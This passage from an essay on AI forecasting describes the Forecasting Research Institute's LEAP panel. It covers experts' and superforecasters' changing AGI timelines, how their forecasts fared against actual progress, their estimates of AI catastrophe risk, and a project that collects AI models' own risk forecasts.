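Others have been less cautious. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither defined the term. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has slipped since it was used mainly in technical papers. Bostrom could therefore settle the question before 2030 by adopting a looser definition, even if AI made no further progress.

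## New forecasts from experts and superforecasters in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, FRI has surveyed a new group of experts and superforecasters about AI roughly once a month. It calls the project the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and plans to run it for at least three years. Because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can see whether individuals change their minds.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which are called waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. FRI also recruited 60 superforecasters through Good Judgment, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a wave and the median superforecaster spent 90.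 Experts get $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy and for good written rationales. Unlike in the tournament, participants don't work in teams or try to persuade one another.

The experts are also a different sample. Those in the tournament had volunteered for four months of debate about existential risk, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup. For LEAP, FRI looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Using criteria designed to overcount ties to effective altruism, it identified such ties among 28% of the experts who answered and 14% of those it had invited. Giving less weight to the answers of experts with these ties made little difference to the results. But weighting can't correct for differences that FRI didn't measure, and fewer than a tenth of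 the roughly 4,000 experts on its lists took part.

The superforecasters come from much the same pool as those in the tournament, so comparisons over time are safer for their forecasts than for the experts'.

### Expected progress in summer 2025

In the first wave, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI would be a capable assistant that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With moderate progress, it could do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, it would match or surpass the best people in most fields, compress years of research into weeks or months, and run companies as well as highly competent chief executives. On average, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and superforecasters 14%.

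These numbers are answers to FRI's question about what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this percentage differs from the probability of rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might see a 40% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 39%, but the most likely share is about 5%, and she could reasonably give either answer. FRI revised its report after this criticism, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's figure alone, since both groups answered the same question.

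The groups also differed modestly on other questions. Murphy and colleagues compared them on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. They found no statistically significant difference in 69% of these forecasts, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. One of the larger disagreements was about driverless cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts only about drug discovery. They expected 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while experts expected 25%.

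### How the forecasts of AI progress fared

Both groups underestimated AI, as they had in the tournament. The median expert in the first wave expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025. Experts had also given a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

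Todd's own forecast for the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. The actual score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had already reached $100 billion in July. The errors were smaller for the use of AI at work. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

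Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the tournament's results on AI, but it comes from a few questions, several of them about the same improvements in mathematics and programming. Todd attributes some of his own errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Some of other people's errors may have the same cause.

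### AGI timelines in spring 2026

By Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives these figures, which are medians except for the average ratings of AI's impact:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
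| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Impact of AI by 2040, as forecast in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Impact of AI by 2040, as forecast in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |

AGI here means a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question was when, if ever, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists.

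The dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters are conditional on AGI arriving this century. With an 80% chance that it does, the median expert's forecasts imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts that year at about 2057. If superforecasters' dates are similarly spread, their equivalent year is about 2054.

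The tournament's superforecasters had a median of 2060 for advanced AI, which only had to pass four tests. LEAP's superforecasters come from a similar pool and gave an earlier date for what looks like a much harder target, so superforecasters' timelines have very probably shortened. The experts' later date, about 2057 instead of 2046, isn't good evidence that any expert came to expect slower progress, because the target is harder and most of the new experts are economists, policy specialists and others who would not have been among the tournament's AI experts. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes, a group's forecast can change just because different people are forecasting.

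A question repeated within LEAP avoids this problem. In Waves 1 and 8, FRI asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The impact figures in the table cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Experts' forecasts rose by 0.20 and superforecasters' by 0.39, so the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

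This is the best available evidence that the same people's expectations have converged, mostly because superforecasters changed their forecasts. It is only indirect evidence about timelines, because a person can expect AGI in 2035 and still think that society will take decades to adopt it. Wave 1 didn't include a question about the date of AGI, so nobody can calculate how many years each group's timeline shifted between the waves.

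Individual ratings also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point, 11% lowered theirs by more than one point, and the rest stayed within a point of their earlier answer. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have answered inconsistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help to separate real changes of belief from noise. Two surveys are too few for this, especially as well-informed forecasters sometimes reverse direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

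Even the new forecasts soon looked slow on the length of software tasks AI could complete. The median expert and superforecaster in Wave 8 expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. When the survey opened, the best figure was an hour and a half. Before it closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

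### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of those living when the five years began. This is nearly the same as the tournament's definition of AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their medians on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. The table sets them beside the tournament's forecasts:

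| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' forecasts are, in ratio terms, almost exactly halfway between those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters. This does not show that experts became less worried after 2022. The definition barely changed, but LEAP surveyed different experts, who seem to be less pessimistic about catastrophe in general. They gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, half the 20% that the tournament's experts gave and close to the superforecasters' 9%. A change of opinion about AI alone would not easily explain a drop that large. The 2030 forecasts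 are also harder to compare because less than five years remained in 2026, compared with about eight in 2022.

FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives median forecasts of catastrophe for experts but not for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two groups' risk estimates has changed. It also doesn't include forecasts of extinction, on which the tournament's groups disagreed more than they did on catastrophe.

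The summary does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert gave it 62%. Superforecasters evidently don't doubt that AI can do serious harm. But someone could be confident that such an event will happen and still think it almost impossible that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. In the written rationales, some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill so many.

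### Did risk estimates rise as timelines shortened?

The panel's published forecasts aren't enough to answer this for either group, because Wave 9 provides only one set of catastrophe forecasts. The summaries of Waves 8 and 9 report AGI dates and catastrophe forecasts separately, without the correlation between individuals' answers. FRI should be able to calculate that correlation, since it surveyed the same panel twice within two months. If 250 experts and superforecasters answered both questions, FRI would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25. Too few people in the tournament gave both forecasts to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

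In their conditional forecasts, the experts considered catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 five times as likely if AI progress by 2030 is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their rationales that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Participants in the 2023 collaboration had disagreed about whether very rapid economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, but their question counted only production under human control, while LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do.

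A fivefold difference is almost as large as the 5.6-fold gap between AI experts and superforecasters on catastrophe by 2100 in the tournament. But for speed alone to produce it, one group would have to be certain of rapid progress and the other certain of slow progress. The real disagreement in summer 2025 was much smaller. As a rough calculation, one can treat the experts' Wave 1 answers as probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress, 28% for slow and 49% for moderate. Their overall forecast of 5% then implies a risk of about 4.4% if progress is moderate:

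0.23 × 10% + 0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 4.4% ≈ 5%

If the experts had given rapid progress a 14% probability, as the superforecasters did, and moved the other nine percentage points to moderate progress, their forecast would have fallen only to about 4.5%.

This calculation covers only the speed of progress up to 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until then may still expect AGI by 2045, so disagreement about later decades could matter more. The conditional forecasts also don't isolate the effect of speed. A world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or fiercer competition between companies, and forecasters will probably take this into account.

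### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects AI models' forecasts of AI catastrophe and reports the median. It began with four models, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On 10 September, their median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double those of the LEAP experts.

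AIRO also measures how the forecasts change if AI capabilities advance faster or slower than expected. Each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming a higher or lower score. When each model assumed a score to which it had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. That factor would raise the 0.47% median to about 0.67%.

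FRI takes these forecasts seriously because the best AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on its forecasting test, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That test uses questions whose answers soon become known, so it has the same limitation as the superforecasters' own record. The models are also not an independent check on human opinion. FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that they search the web and read sources before answering, and those sources may include the forecasts people made in the tournament and in LEAP.
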